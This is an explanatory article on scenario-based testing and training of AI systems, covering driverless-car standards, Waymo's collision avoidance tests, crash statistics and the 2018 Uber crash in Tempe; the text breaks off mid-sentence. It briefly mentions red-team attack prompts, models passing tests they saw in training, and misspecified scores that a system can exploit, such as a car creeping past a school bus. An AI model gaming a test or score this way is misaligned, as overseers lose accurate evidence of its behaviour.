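# Teaching and testing AI behaviour with scenarios written by its designers, and the failures they miss

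## What an authored scenario is and how a set of them can leave gaps

Developers of driverless cars and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) use scenarios, which are described or simulated situations, to test or train their systems. Some scenarios come from recordings of real use. Others are authored, meaning that a designer invented them or instructed a program or a model to invent them. All the scenarios a developer uses for one purpose, such as approving a software release or training good conduct, form a scenario set.

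Authoring scenarios lets developers examine situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. But a set of authored scenarios can include only what its authors think of or what the models they prompt generate, while the public will use the finished system in whatever situations arise.

### From a wish to a scenario

In most of the United States, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and wait until the lights go off. To test whether a driverless car will "behave properly around school buses", a designer has to turn that aim into a specific scenario. The designer first chooses a situation, such as a dry two-lane street in daylight, with the bus at the kerb and its lights flashing. The participants could be the bus, the driverless car coming the other way, and a child about to cross. The designer then sets the expected response, which is to stop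 short of the bus and stay there, and decides how to score it. The car might pass if it halts at least five metres away and does not move until the lights go off.

Engineers separate the description of events from the judgement on them. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the driving-safety standard ISO 21448, which defines a scenario as a description of how several scenes follow one another in time. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. A designer can therefore describe the bus, the street and the child perfectly and still choose the wrong criterion.

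Developers use authored scenarios in three ways. One is to test a system before release. They run it through the set, usually in simulation, and use the results to help decide whether to release it.

Another use of authored scenarios is to generate training data. A language-model developer writes down the conduct it wants, sometimes in a long document called a constitution. The developer then has a model write conversations in which that conduct matters, along with good replies, and trains the system on them. The system learns to produce the expected response, so a mistake in that response ends up in the system's behaviour, whereas in a test it would affect only the results.

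Developers also have models write large numbers of attacks, which are prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. This practice is known as red-team synthesis. The scoring is reversed, because an attack succeeds when the system misbehaves.

A gap means something different in each use. If a test set lacks a situation, a fault can go unnoticed, and if an attack set lacks one, an outsider may find the weakness first. Training is meant to produce good conduct even in situations the examples don't cover, so a situation missing from the training set is a risk, but it is not a failure unless the system behaves badly there.

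### Levels of description

"A car meets a stopped school bus" covers an endless number of possible events. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels for turning such a phrase into something a simulator can run. A functional scenario is described in words, such as a car following a truck round a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and their ranges, here lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle along the lane. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. The designer can also state how probable each value is and how variables are related, such as lane width and curve radius. Choosing one number for every variable gives a concrete scenario, which is the only kind that can be turned into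 a test.

Later work added an abstract level between the functional and the logical. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, trace its history and tidy up the definitions. A logical scenario is a recipe: pick numbers from the ranges and a run comes out. An abstract scenario is a formal condition that any given run either meets or does not. For the school bus, the four levels might look like this (the numbers are invented):

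| Level | The school bus example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches a stopped school bus from the opposite direction while a child crosses |
| Abstract | The lights start flashing before the car reaches the bus; the child steps out after the lights start |
| Logical | Car speed 20–60 km/h; distance to the bus when the lights start 10–80 m; child's speed 0.5–3 m/s |
| Concrete | 43 km/h; 31 m; 1.4 m/s |

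Neurohr and colleagues also clear up an ambiguity that matters for simulation. Menzel's definition left open whether a concrete scenario fixes the whole course of events or only the start. In their formal version, a completed run is a function $C: T \to \mathcal{S}$, which assigns a scene to each moment. A tester usually specifies less than this beforehand, writing only a starting scene and leaving the rest to models of how each participant moves. In their example, one actor starts at the point (−50, 100) with velocity (10, −5). Under a model that keeps the velocity constant, the actor is at (150, 0) after 20 time units. Under a model that halts the actor after 5 units, it ends at (0, 75). The same written test can therefore produce different events. For instance, a simulated child who always walks at a steady pace and one who turns back for a dropped glove can start with the same position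 and velocity.

### How combinations multiply

Suppose the designer chooses ten factors for the school bus, such as the car's speed, the weather, the width of the road and the position of the child, and allows each only five values. That gives $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ concrete scenarios. At one minute each, they would take more than 18 years of simulated time. An eleventh factor raises the count to nearly 49 million.

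Real cases involve even more possible scenarios. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, modelled the motorway situations relevant to adaptive cruise control, a driver aid that only adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Even with just three classes for each continuous quantity, such as rain or temperature, their model had 197 features and described 152 trillion concrete scenarios.

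Testers therefore sample, often by making sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Ten factors with five values each give 45 pairs of factors and 25 value pairs for each, or 1,125 value pairs in all. One test contains 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. But there are 15,000 triples, and one test contains only 120, so a set of fifty tests can cover at most 6,000. A developer could truthfully report that such a set covers every pair, even though at least three-fifths of the triples never occur in it.

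Birkemeyer and Schaefer compared ways of selecting scenarios by planting one fault in each of 62 copies of the cruise control and counting how many faults each set of scenarios exposed. Eighty scenarios that covered every pair of features did better than seven that covered each feature once. Randomly selected sets did about as well at the median, but their results varied more from one draw to the next.

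In a related experiment, *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, by Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, compared values that experts had fixed in advance with values drawn at random from the same sub-ranges. In the larger sets, the random values exposed significantly more planted faults, probably because a typical speed on a straight road is not typical in a sharp bend, and an expert who fixes one value for both misses the difference. The faults were artificial and confined to a single driver aid, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a designer's judgement of what is representative can itself leave a gap.

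### Where the system works, and how often each thing happens

No developer needs to test everything. A driverless system has an operational design domain, the conditions (places, roads, weather, hours) in which its developer intends it to work. A car that operates only in Phoenix doesn't need scenarios with snow, provided it can detect when conditions fall outside its domain.

The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs when the system is in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the design domain amounts to an operational profile without the frequencies. Coverage, the share of some list of situations that a scenario set includes, also leaves out frequency, so a developer can reach 100% coverage without learning how likely a crash is on the next trip.

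Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an old finding about large IBM software systems, where more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could remove hundreds of these and leave users hardly any safer, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years might help more than removing all of them. Ordinary driving samples situations as they come, so it tends to find the frequent faults, whereas authored scenarios find the faults their writers looked for. Zhao and colleagues show that which method works better depends on how faults are spread over the situations. A tester needs a known operational profile to turn scenario results into a probability of failure, because coverage alone is only a count.

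### ISO 21448: known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The car industry has a standard built around the possibility that the scenario set is incomplete. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software error. But a car with no fault can still do something dangerous, because its camera misreads an unusual scene or because nobody specified what it should do there. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers these hazards and explicitly includes the shortcomings of AI-based algorithms. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so it has no counterpart to the attack prompts that language-model developers generate.

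ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: does the developer know of the scenario, and does it cause hazardous behaviour?

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system being tested, so the same scenario with a stopped bus can fall in area 1 for one manufacturer and area 2 for another.

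Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the developer must evaluate the risk in area 2 and modify the system until that risk is acceptable. The developer does not know the scenarios in area 3, so it cannot evaluate them one by one and must use statistical testing to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues also stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk, a point that diagrams of the four areas tend to obscure. A thousand unknown hazardous scenarios that almost never occur can matter less than one that occurs every week.

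The ISO standard requires a set of scenarios that covers the design domain and foreseeable misuse, and that helps to shrink the hazardous areas. It prescribes neither a method for generating such a set nor a measure of whether a developer has succeeded. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed 159 articles on generating driving scenarios and concluded that none of the existing techniques meets the standard's requirements. It also notes that the safety argument needs some knowledge of how complete the set is, even though a complete model of the real world is unattainable.

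Generating more scenarios helps with this only up to a point. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that turn conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage into simulated layouts. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of these layouts, the layout counts as a discovery from area 3, and engineers can move it to area 2 and then, after a fix, to area 1. But the agents can discover only layouts they can express in that simulator, and engineers can't tell from the number of discoveries how much of area 3 is left.

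*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the standard presumes developers can write complete-enough specifications before deployment. Menzel and colleagues had already remarked, in a footnote, that a complete set of requirements for highly automated driving is impossible. The 2022 edition partly addresses this with a clause on the operation phase, and it requires developers to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field before they release them. Regulators have moved in the same direction. At a United Nations session in March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the working group on driverless systems explained that the draft UN rules rely more on safety management, safety arguments and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs. ISO opened work on a draft of a second edition in July 2026.

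### What a specification is evidence of

Machine learning researchers had found a similar problem with reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour and that the system learns to maximise. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes its reward function with lawns and dirt paths in mind. The robot later meets lava, which the function doesn't score sensibly, and drives into it. The paper's conference abstract gives the example of a car that drives too fast on snow because its designer had clean roads in mind.

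Their proposal is to treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, and to read that evidence in the light of the environments she was thinking about. Write $w^*$ for the weights she truly cares about, $\tilde{w}$ for the weights she wrote down and $\tilde{M}$ for the environment she had in mind. The assumption is that she probably wrote something that works well there:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)]\right)$$

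Here $\phi(\xi)$ counts what the robot meets along a path $\xi$ (squares of dirt, of grass, of lava), the average is over the paths it would take in $\tilde{M}$ under the written weights, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. If $\tilde{M}$ has no lava, the lava count is zero on every path, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero and drops out. An Alice who dreads lava is then just as likely to have written the formula as an Alice who does not mind it, so the formula is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava. In experiments in a small grid world, a robot that drew this inference and planned cautiously went round the lava.

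The method works only if the robot knows which environments the designer considered. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate formula for each environment and combines the formulas afterwards. This makes the designer's job easier, but it cannot add environments the designer never listed.

A set of school bus scenarios with expected responses is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and a system's perfect score is good evidence of how it behaves in them. Applying either kind of evidence to a different situation requires an assumption about how that situation resembles the ones in the set, and the assumption may be wrong.

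### Four kinds of gap

A scenario set can fall short of real use in four ways. The examples are invented.

| Gap | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing situation | The set has nothing of that kind | A developer trains a homework assistant on conversations with pupils; a worried parent writes in |
| Missing combination | The set has each element, but not together or not in that order | The set has stopped buses and it has thick fog, but no stopped bus in thick fog |
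| Unrealistic version | The set has the situation, in a form that differs from the real one in a way that changes behaviour | Simulated children cross at a steady walk; real ones run, stop and turn back |
| Wrong target | The set has the situation, but the response or score that counts as good is mistaken | The score rewards short waits so heavily that a car gains by creeping past the bus |

The main reason to separate these four gaps is that their remedies differ. Adding new kinds of scenarios helps with missing situations, and combining elements systematically helps with missing combinations, within the limits of the arithmetic above. Neither helps with an unrealistic version of a situation, which requires improving the simulator or the simulated people. UN News (2026) reports a rule relevant to this kind of gap: the UN's global rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to ensure that their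 virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. A wrong target is arguably the hardest gap to notice from inside, because the system passes and each further scenario scored the same way reinforces the mistake.

The borders between these kinds of gap are not sharp. Whether fog with a bus is a missing combination or a missing situation depends on how finely the designer divides up the world, and every real event is new if described in enough detail. A sensible test is whether the author had considered the elements at all. If fog appears nowhere in the set, the situation is missing, but if fog and buses appear only separately, the combination is missing.

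### What would show that a scenario set missed a failure

An accident or a harmful conversation shows that a scenario set was at fault only if three conditions hold. The failure must have occurred in use, and not only in a researcher's demonstration. A scenario set for that behaviour must have existed beforehand. Finally, either the set must have lacked the situation, or the system must have passed when tested on it.

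The last condition excludes cases where the system failed the relevant scenario and the developer released it anyway. These are easy to confuse with gaps, but the scenarios exposed the failure and the problem was the decision to release. The condition also helps to identify the kind of gap, because a set that lacked the event suggests a missing situation or combination, while a pass suggests that the scenario was unrealistic or had the wrong target. A pass can still mislead, since the car may have passed at 43 km/h and failed in the street at 55.

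Outsiders can usually establish that a system failed from crash reports, recalls or published conversations. They can often establish that a scenario set existed, because developers like to describe their testing. But they often don't know what the set contained, because developers rarely publish their test sets. This is partly for secrecy and partly because a language model that has seen the test questions in training can pass without having the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The evidence of what a set contained is therefore often indirect. A developer that adds school bus scenarios after an incident probably had too few before it, but it may have had some, and the system may have passed them.

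## Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains in unusual detail how the company built the scenario set it used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues all worked for Waymo and did not release the scenarios, but they give the size of the set, the rule for passing and a count of road events that the set had missed.

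The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The Waymo car has to brake or swerve at once, and Waymo calls its part in the conflict the responder role.

### Building the scenarios

The engineers started with a description language, a fixed vocabulary for traffic conflicts. It has terms for the type of road user, where each user starts and finishes, the signs and signals, the features of the road and the manoeuvre. Combining the terms gives a long list of functional scenarios, such as a car pulling out of a driveway into the path of the driverless car.

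The engineers then struck out the combinations they didn't need. Some lay outside the operational design domain. A car that never makes unprotected left turns, for example, doesn't need to be tested on them. Others could not produce a conflict, as when the driverless car and an oncoming vehicle both turn right and their paths never meet. The engineers kept the rest and added factors that might make a conflict harder to handle, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun.

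Next they checked the list against national crash databases to confirm that it covered every known type of crash. Police reports leave out many crashes and contain little about the seconds beforehand, so Waymo also used dashcam footage and naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record ordinary people's driving. These sources also supplied realistic speeds and accelerations. Kusano and colleagues assume that people will keep starting the same kinds of conflict around driverless cars. That is probably right for most conflicts, but records of human drivers can't include conflicts that arise because a car has no driver, such as a pedestrian stepping out to see whether it will stop.

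To turn a functional scenario into concrete ones, the engineers decided which details mattered. For the car leaving a driveway, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, because the conflict happens in the nearest one. Parked cars that hide the driveway matter, as does a free lane to swerve into. Waymo treats vehicles of different shapes or colours as equivalent, and relies on separate tests of its sensors to justify this. Testing every appearance of every object would make the test set hundreds or thousands of times larger.

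Most of the scenarios began on a closed track, where trained drivers acted out the conflict around a car fitted with sensors. Mannequins replaced people when the manoeuvre was too dangerous. Engineers could then alter the recording, for instance by changing another vehicle's speed or position, so that a safe pass on the track became an emergency in simulation. They generated entire scenes, including the sensor data, for high-speed conflicts and for things the track lacked, such as light rail. All the scenarios ran in simulation, with Waymo's driving software processing the recorded or generated data.

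Waymo checked the simulator by restaging about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions as the track did and, in most runs, the simulated car was level with the real one or ahead of it. This makes the simulator more likely to overstate the risk of a collision than to understate it. But the check works only with soft targets that the car can hit harmlessly, so it covers conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists but not those between vehicles.

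Waymo also adds scenarios to the set based on events on the road. When a test driver takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise. If the simulation produces a conflict missing from the set, engineers write a group of scenarios to represent it.

Waymo had to add scenarios again when it moved to San Francisco. It began with the set from its earlier service in the suburbs east of Phoenix and compared recorded driving in the two places. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so the engineers added pedestrians who break out of a crowd into the road. The old set had scooters on the road and scooters on pedestrian crossings, but it did not adequately cover a rider who starts on a crossing and suddenly leaves it. The engineers found this missing combination by looking at a new city rather than by recombining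 elements of the old scenarios.

### The reference driver

A car can't avoid every crash that someone else starts, so a test needs a criterion for which crashes are avoidable. Under ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, a developer can either set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or require the system to prevent any crash that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent.

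Waymo uses a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it took the responder role.

The model's response time depends on how suddenly the conflict develops:

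$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b \times t_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is the time the surprising event takes to unfold, and $a$ and $b$ come from data on human drivers who were watching the road. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 seconds and $b$ is 0.6 (both invented). The modelled driver then responds after 0.6 seconds to a car that cuts in over half a second, and after 1.5 seconds to one that drifts across over two seconds. A smaller $a$ represents a quicker driver. Waymo uses a smaller $a$ for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes those tests stricter. At 30 miles an hour, a driver who responds 0.2 seconds sooner travels almost three metres less before responding.

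The reference driver also has an advantage no human has, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome.

### What counts as a pass

The scenarios fall into groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. One group, for instance, contains vehicles that cut across the car's path at a right angle. In each group, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. It must also meet this standard across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

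The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary, but the injury count includes them. For each impact, a model estimates the probability that someone suffers an injury rated serious (level 3) or worse on a standard medical scale. The impact counts as a serious injury event if that probability reaches 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. The threshold for children is lower because the injury data do not account for age and a child is more likely to be struck by the lower part of the car.

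Suppose a group has 400 scenarios, and the reference driver has 60 collisions, 12 of them serious. The car passes if it has no more collisions, and no more serious ones, than the reference driver. It could still hit 20 road users whom the reference driver avoids, provided it avoids at least 20 whom the reference driver hits. Kusano and colleagues argue that using many groups limits this kind of offsetting. It can still happen within a group. The group of vehicles crossing at right angles includes left turns, right turns and vehicles going straight on, so good results in one of these can hide poor results in another.

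Waymo also tries not to fill the set with scenarios that are very easy or impossible for the reference driver. If both drivers avoid a crash, or neither can, the scenario adds nothing to the comparison. To check the mix, engineers change the reference driver's response time and test whether its failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. In a group of 100 scenarios, a rise from 20 failures to 35 would show that response time affects the results. A rise from one failure to two could be due to chance, so the engineers would collect more scenarios for that group.

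This is a sensible way to compare two drivers, but it selects scenarios by how hard they are for a model of a human driver. Software may fail where a human would have no trouble, perhaps because it misreads an odd shape on an empty road. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are possible and leave them to Waymo's other methods.

### The results

The set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Pedestrians and cyclists featured in 48% and other vehicles in 52%. The car met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. Because light fog was within the operational design domain, Waymo ran the entire set again with simulated fog, which is a direct way to look for missing combinations.

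Kusano and colleagues do not give the scores for each group, so outsiders can't tell by how much the car passed. They describe one group, with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, where the new software did worse than the previous release. The older software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the software still passed the group.

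That may well have been the right decision, but it shows how much depends on the score. Either better driving raised the collision count or the engineers excused worse driving, and the published details do not show which. Measured against the reference driver, the difference was only one collision, because the car's new behaviour also changed when the reference driver began to react. This suggests that the reference driver inherits some of the car's approach to the conflict. If so, the test is better for judging an emergency response than for judging whether a more careful approach would have avoided the emergency.

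### What the tests leave out

The tests exclude conflicts that the car starts, such as by pulling out in front of someone. They also exclude faults such as a failed sensor, which Waymo examines through hazard analysis and hardware tests. They don't cover follow-on collisions either, such as when the car brakes hard to avoid a cyclist and a van hits it from behind, because estimating that risk would require predicting how other drivers react.

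The tests also don't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so a conflict with fifty variations counts fifty times, however rare it is. The results show whether the car can handle certain kinds of conflict, but without an operational profile they can't yield a crash rate, and Waymo does not use them to estimate one.

Waymo relies largely on other methods to find unknown situations. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated deployments, in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. These simulations can reveal failures that no scenario author thought of, but the recordings contain only situations that Waymo's vehicles have already met.

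Waymo chose a fixed set of scenarios, rather than having a program search for ones in which each new release fails, because engineers can't easily compare two releases that faced different tests. The disadvantage is that the developers know the set. Kusano and colleagues note that engineers can also use it to check individual software changes during development, so it is not a held-out test. Engineers can fix the failures it exposes without necessarily improving the car's response to conflicts outside the set.

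### Does the set converge?

Kusano and colleagues conclude that Waymo's process "converges to a representative set of responder role scenarios" for a given operational design domain. The set covers only conflicts that others start and that the car "might reasonably encounter". Since the scenarios have no frequencies attached, "representative" can only mean that the set includes each important kind of conflict, not that it includes them in the same proportions as on the road.

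The best evidence on this claim is a review of 419 simulated collisions. In each, a test driver had taken over on the road, and the simulation showed a crash that another road user had started. The scenario set did not cover 106 (25%) of these collisions. Forty-six of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not anticipated.

A human had intervened in these events and the crashes happened only in simulation, so they were not failures in public service. The events were also unusually difficult, so 25% is not the share of all conflicts that the set missed. But they show that a large, systematically built set still had substantial gaps shortly before the driverless service began. Many of the gaps involved familiar situations, since the designers had thought of driveways and parked cars but not of everything a driver might do when leaving one.

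Convergence is a trend, so a single figure can't show it. If Waymo reviewed another 419 events after adding the missing scenarios, and then another 419, the uncovered share should keep falling. Shares of 25%, 12% and 5% would support the claim, while 25%, 23% and 26% would count against it, because new kinds of conflict would be appearing as fast as the engineers could add scenarios for them. The reviewers would have to define "covered" the same way each time, since a looser definition would lower the share without improving the set. A move to a new city could also raise the share again.

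Even a falling share would not account for conflicts too rare to appear in the sample, a problem that the statistical methods in a later section address. The 2022 results therefore support a weaker claim, that Waymo has a working process for finding and filling gaps.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release. One is collision avoidance testing. Another covers scenarios with a high potential for injury, including how quickly Waymo is still discovering new ones. A falling discovery rate would be evidence that Waymo's known scenarios were getting closer to covering all of the most dangerous conflicts. The paper gives neither the rate nor a target for it.

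Waymo treats obeying the rules of the road as a separate criterion, with its own scenario groups and minimum scores. The separation makes sense because a car can break a traffic law even when no other road user does anything surprising. It also means that passing the collision avoidance tests is weak evidence of lawful driving.

### New standards and generated scenes

ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them, and it complements the broader framework of ISO 34502. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) lists ISO 34505 as published on 30 June 2025.

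Researchers have turned to large AI models to write scenarios or generate the scenes themselves. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys. They found no standard way to measure the quality of generated scenarios and poor coverage of specific operational design domains. They also warned that a language model can write a coherent description of a scenario in which the vehicles move in physically impossible ways.

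In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its own generator, the World Model, which is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or take a recorded drive and make the car follow a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

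This removes a constraint on the 2022 method. Engineers no longer need a track, a mannequin or a recording from the fleet to create a situation, so they can add a missing one soon after someone thinks of it. They still have to think of the situation, or have another model propose it, and decide what the car should do.

Realism is harder to judge. Waymo's vehicles have probably never scanned an elephant in traffic, so engineers have little real lidar data to compare with the generated data. Waymo shows videos of the scenes but gives no measurements of their accuracy. Converting ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation should help, because the visible part of the scene then comes from a real place. The model still has to infer the lidar data, however.

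### The crash record

The strongest evidence in Waymo's favour is its safety record on public roads. Waymo (2026) announced its latest figures on 24 September. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The data cover only surface streets, and Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

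The improvement varies with the type of crash. These are some of the figures for crashes in which anyone was injured:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Many of the collision avoidance tests involve intersections, pedestrians or cyclists, so the large reductions in those types of crash are encouraging. The smallest reduction in the table is for rear-end crashes. The difference may be unrelated to the tests, because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. But a car that brakes hard to avoid one crash can be hit from behind, and the tests don't cover that risk.

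The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study that used a different method. Its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million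 driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

There are several objections to these comparisons:

- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, nobody reports to the police. Removing that adjustment entirely would reduce the 82% to about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment.
- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% fewer.
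- **Freeways.** Both comparisons exclude them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The exclusion is fair to both sides, but it leaves Waymo's freeway driving unassessed.
- **The human benchmark.** It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has no crash rate for its attentive reference driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The road data therefore show that Waymo's cars do better than current drivers as a whole, which is a lower standard than the one in the collision avoidance tests.
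- **Waymo's own mileage.** The IIHS study also depends on it, as no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, on a small sample. Waymo's data on injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two sources count different crashes over different periods. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS used figures for whole urban areas. If Waymo's cars spend more time in the busy centre of San Francisco than other drivers do, the IIHS method would understate their advantage there.

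None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the overall finding. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on surface streets than human drivers do, so its release process probably doesn't miss common and dangerous conflicts on a large scale. But the crash record reflects all of Waymo's safety work, so it can't show how much the collision avoidance tests contributed. A fault confined to rare situations would also barely change the record, because it is an average over every mile. And the record counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car illegally passes a stopped school bus, the behaviour behind a later Waymo recall, without hitting anyone.

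## Two pedestrian crashes: Uber in Tempe (2018) and Cruise in San Francisco (2023)

Crash rates show how often driverless cars hurt people, but not why. Investigators have reconstructed two crashes almost second by second. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her along the street.

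### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling through Tempe at about 45 mph. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

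| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
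| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and typical goal. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, the predicted path was along the lane beside the car's, as it would be for a car or a cyclist. She was actually walking across the road towards the car's lane.

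The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only hard braking could have helped. Uber had restricted hard braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

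Even without the wait, Uber's limits on braking would have prevented the car from stopping in time. The software could decelerate by up to 7 m/s², but the deceleration could build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. Braking at the permitted rate for the whole 1.2 seconds would have reduced the car's speed by

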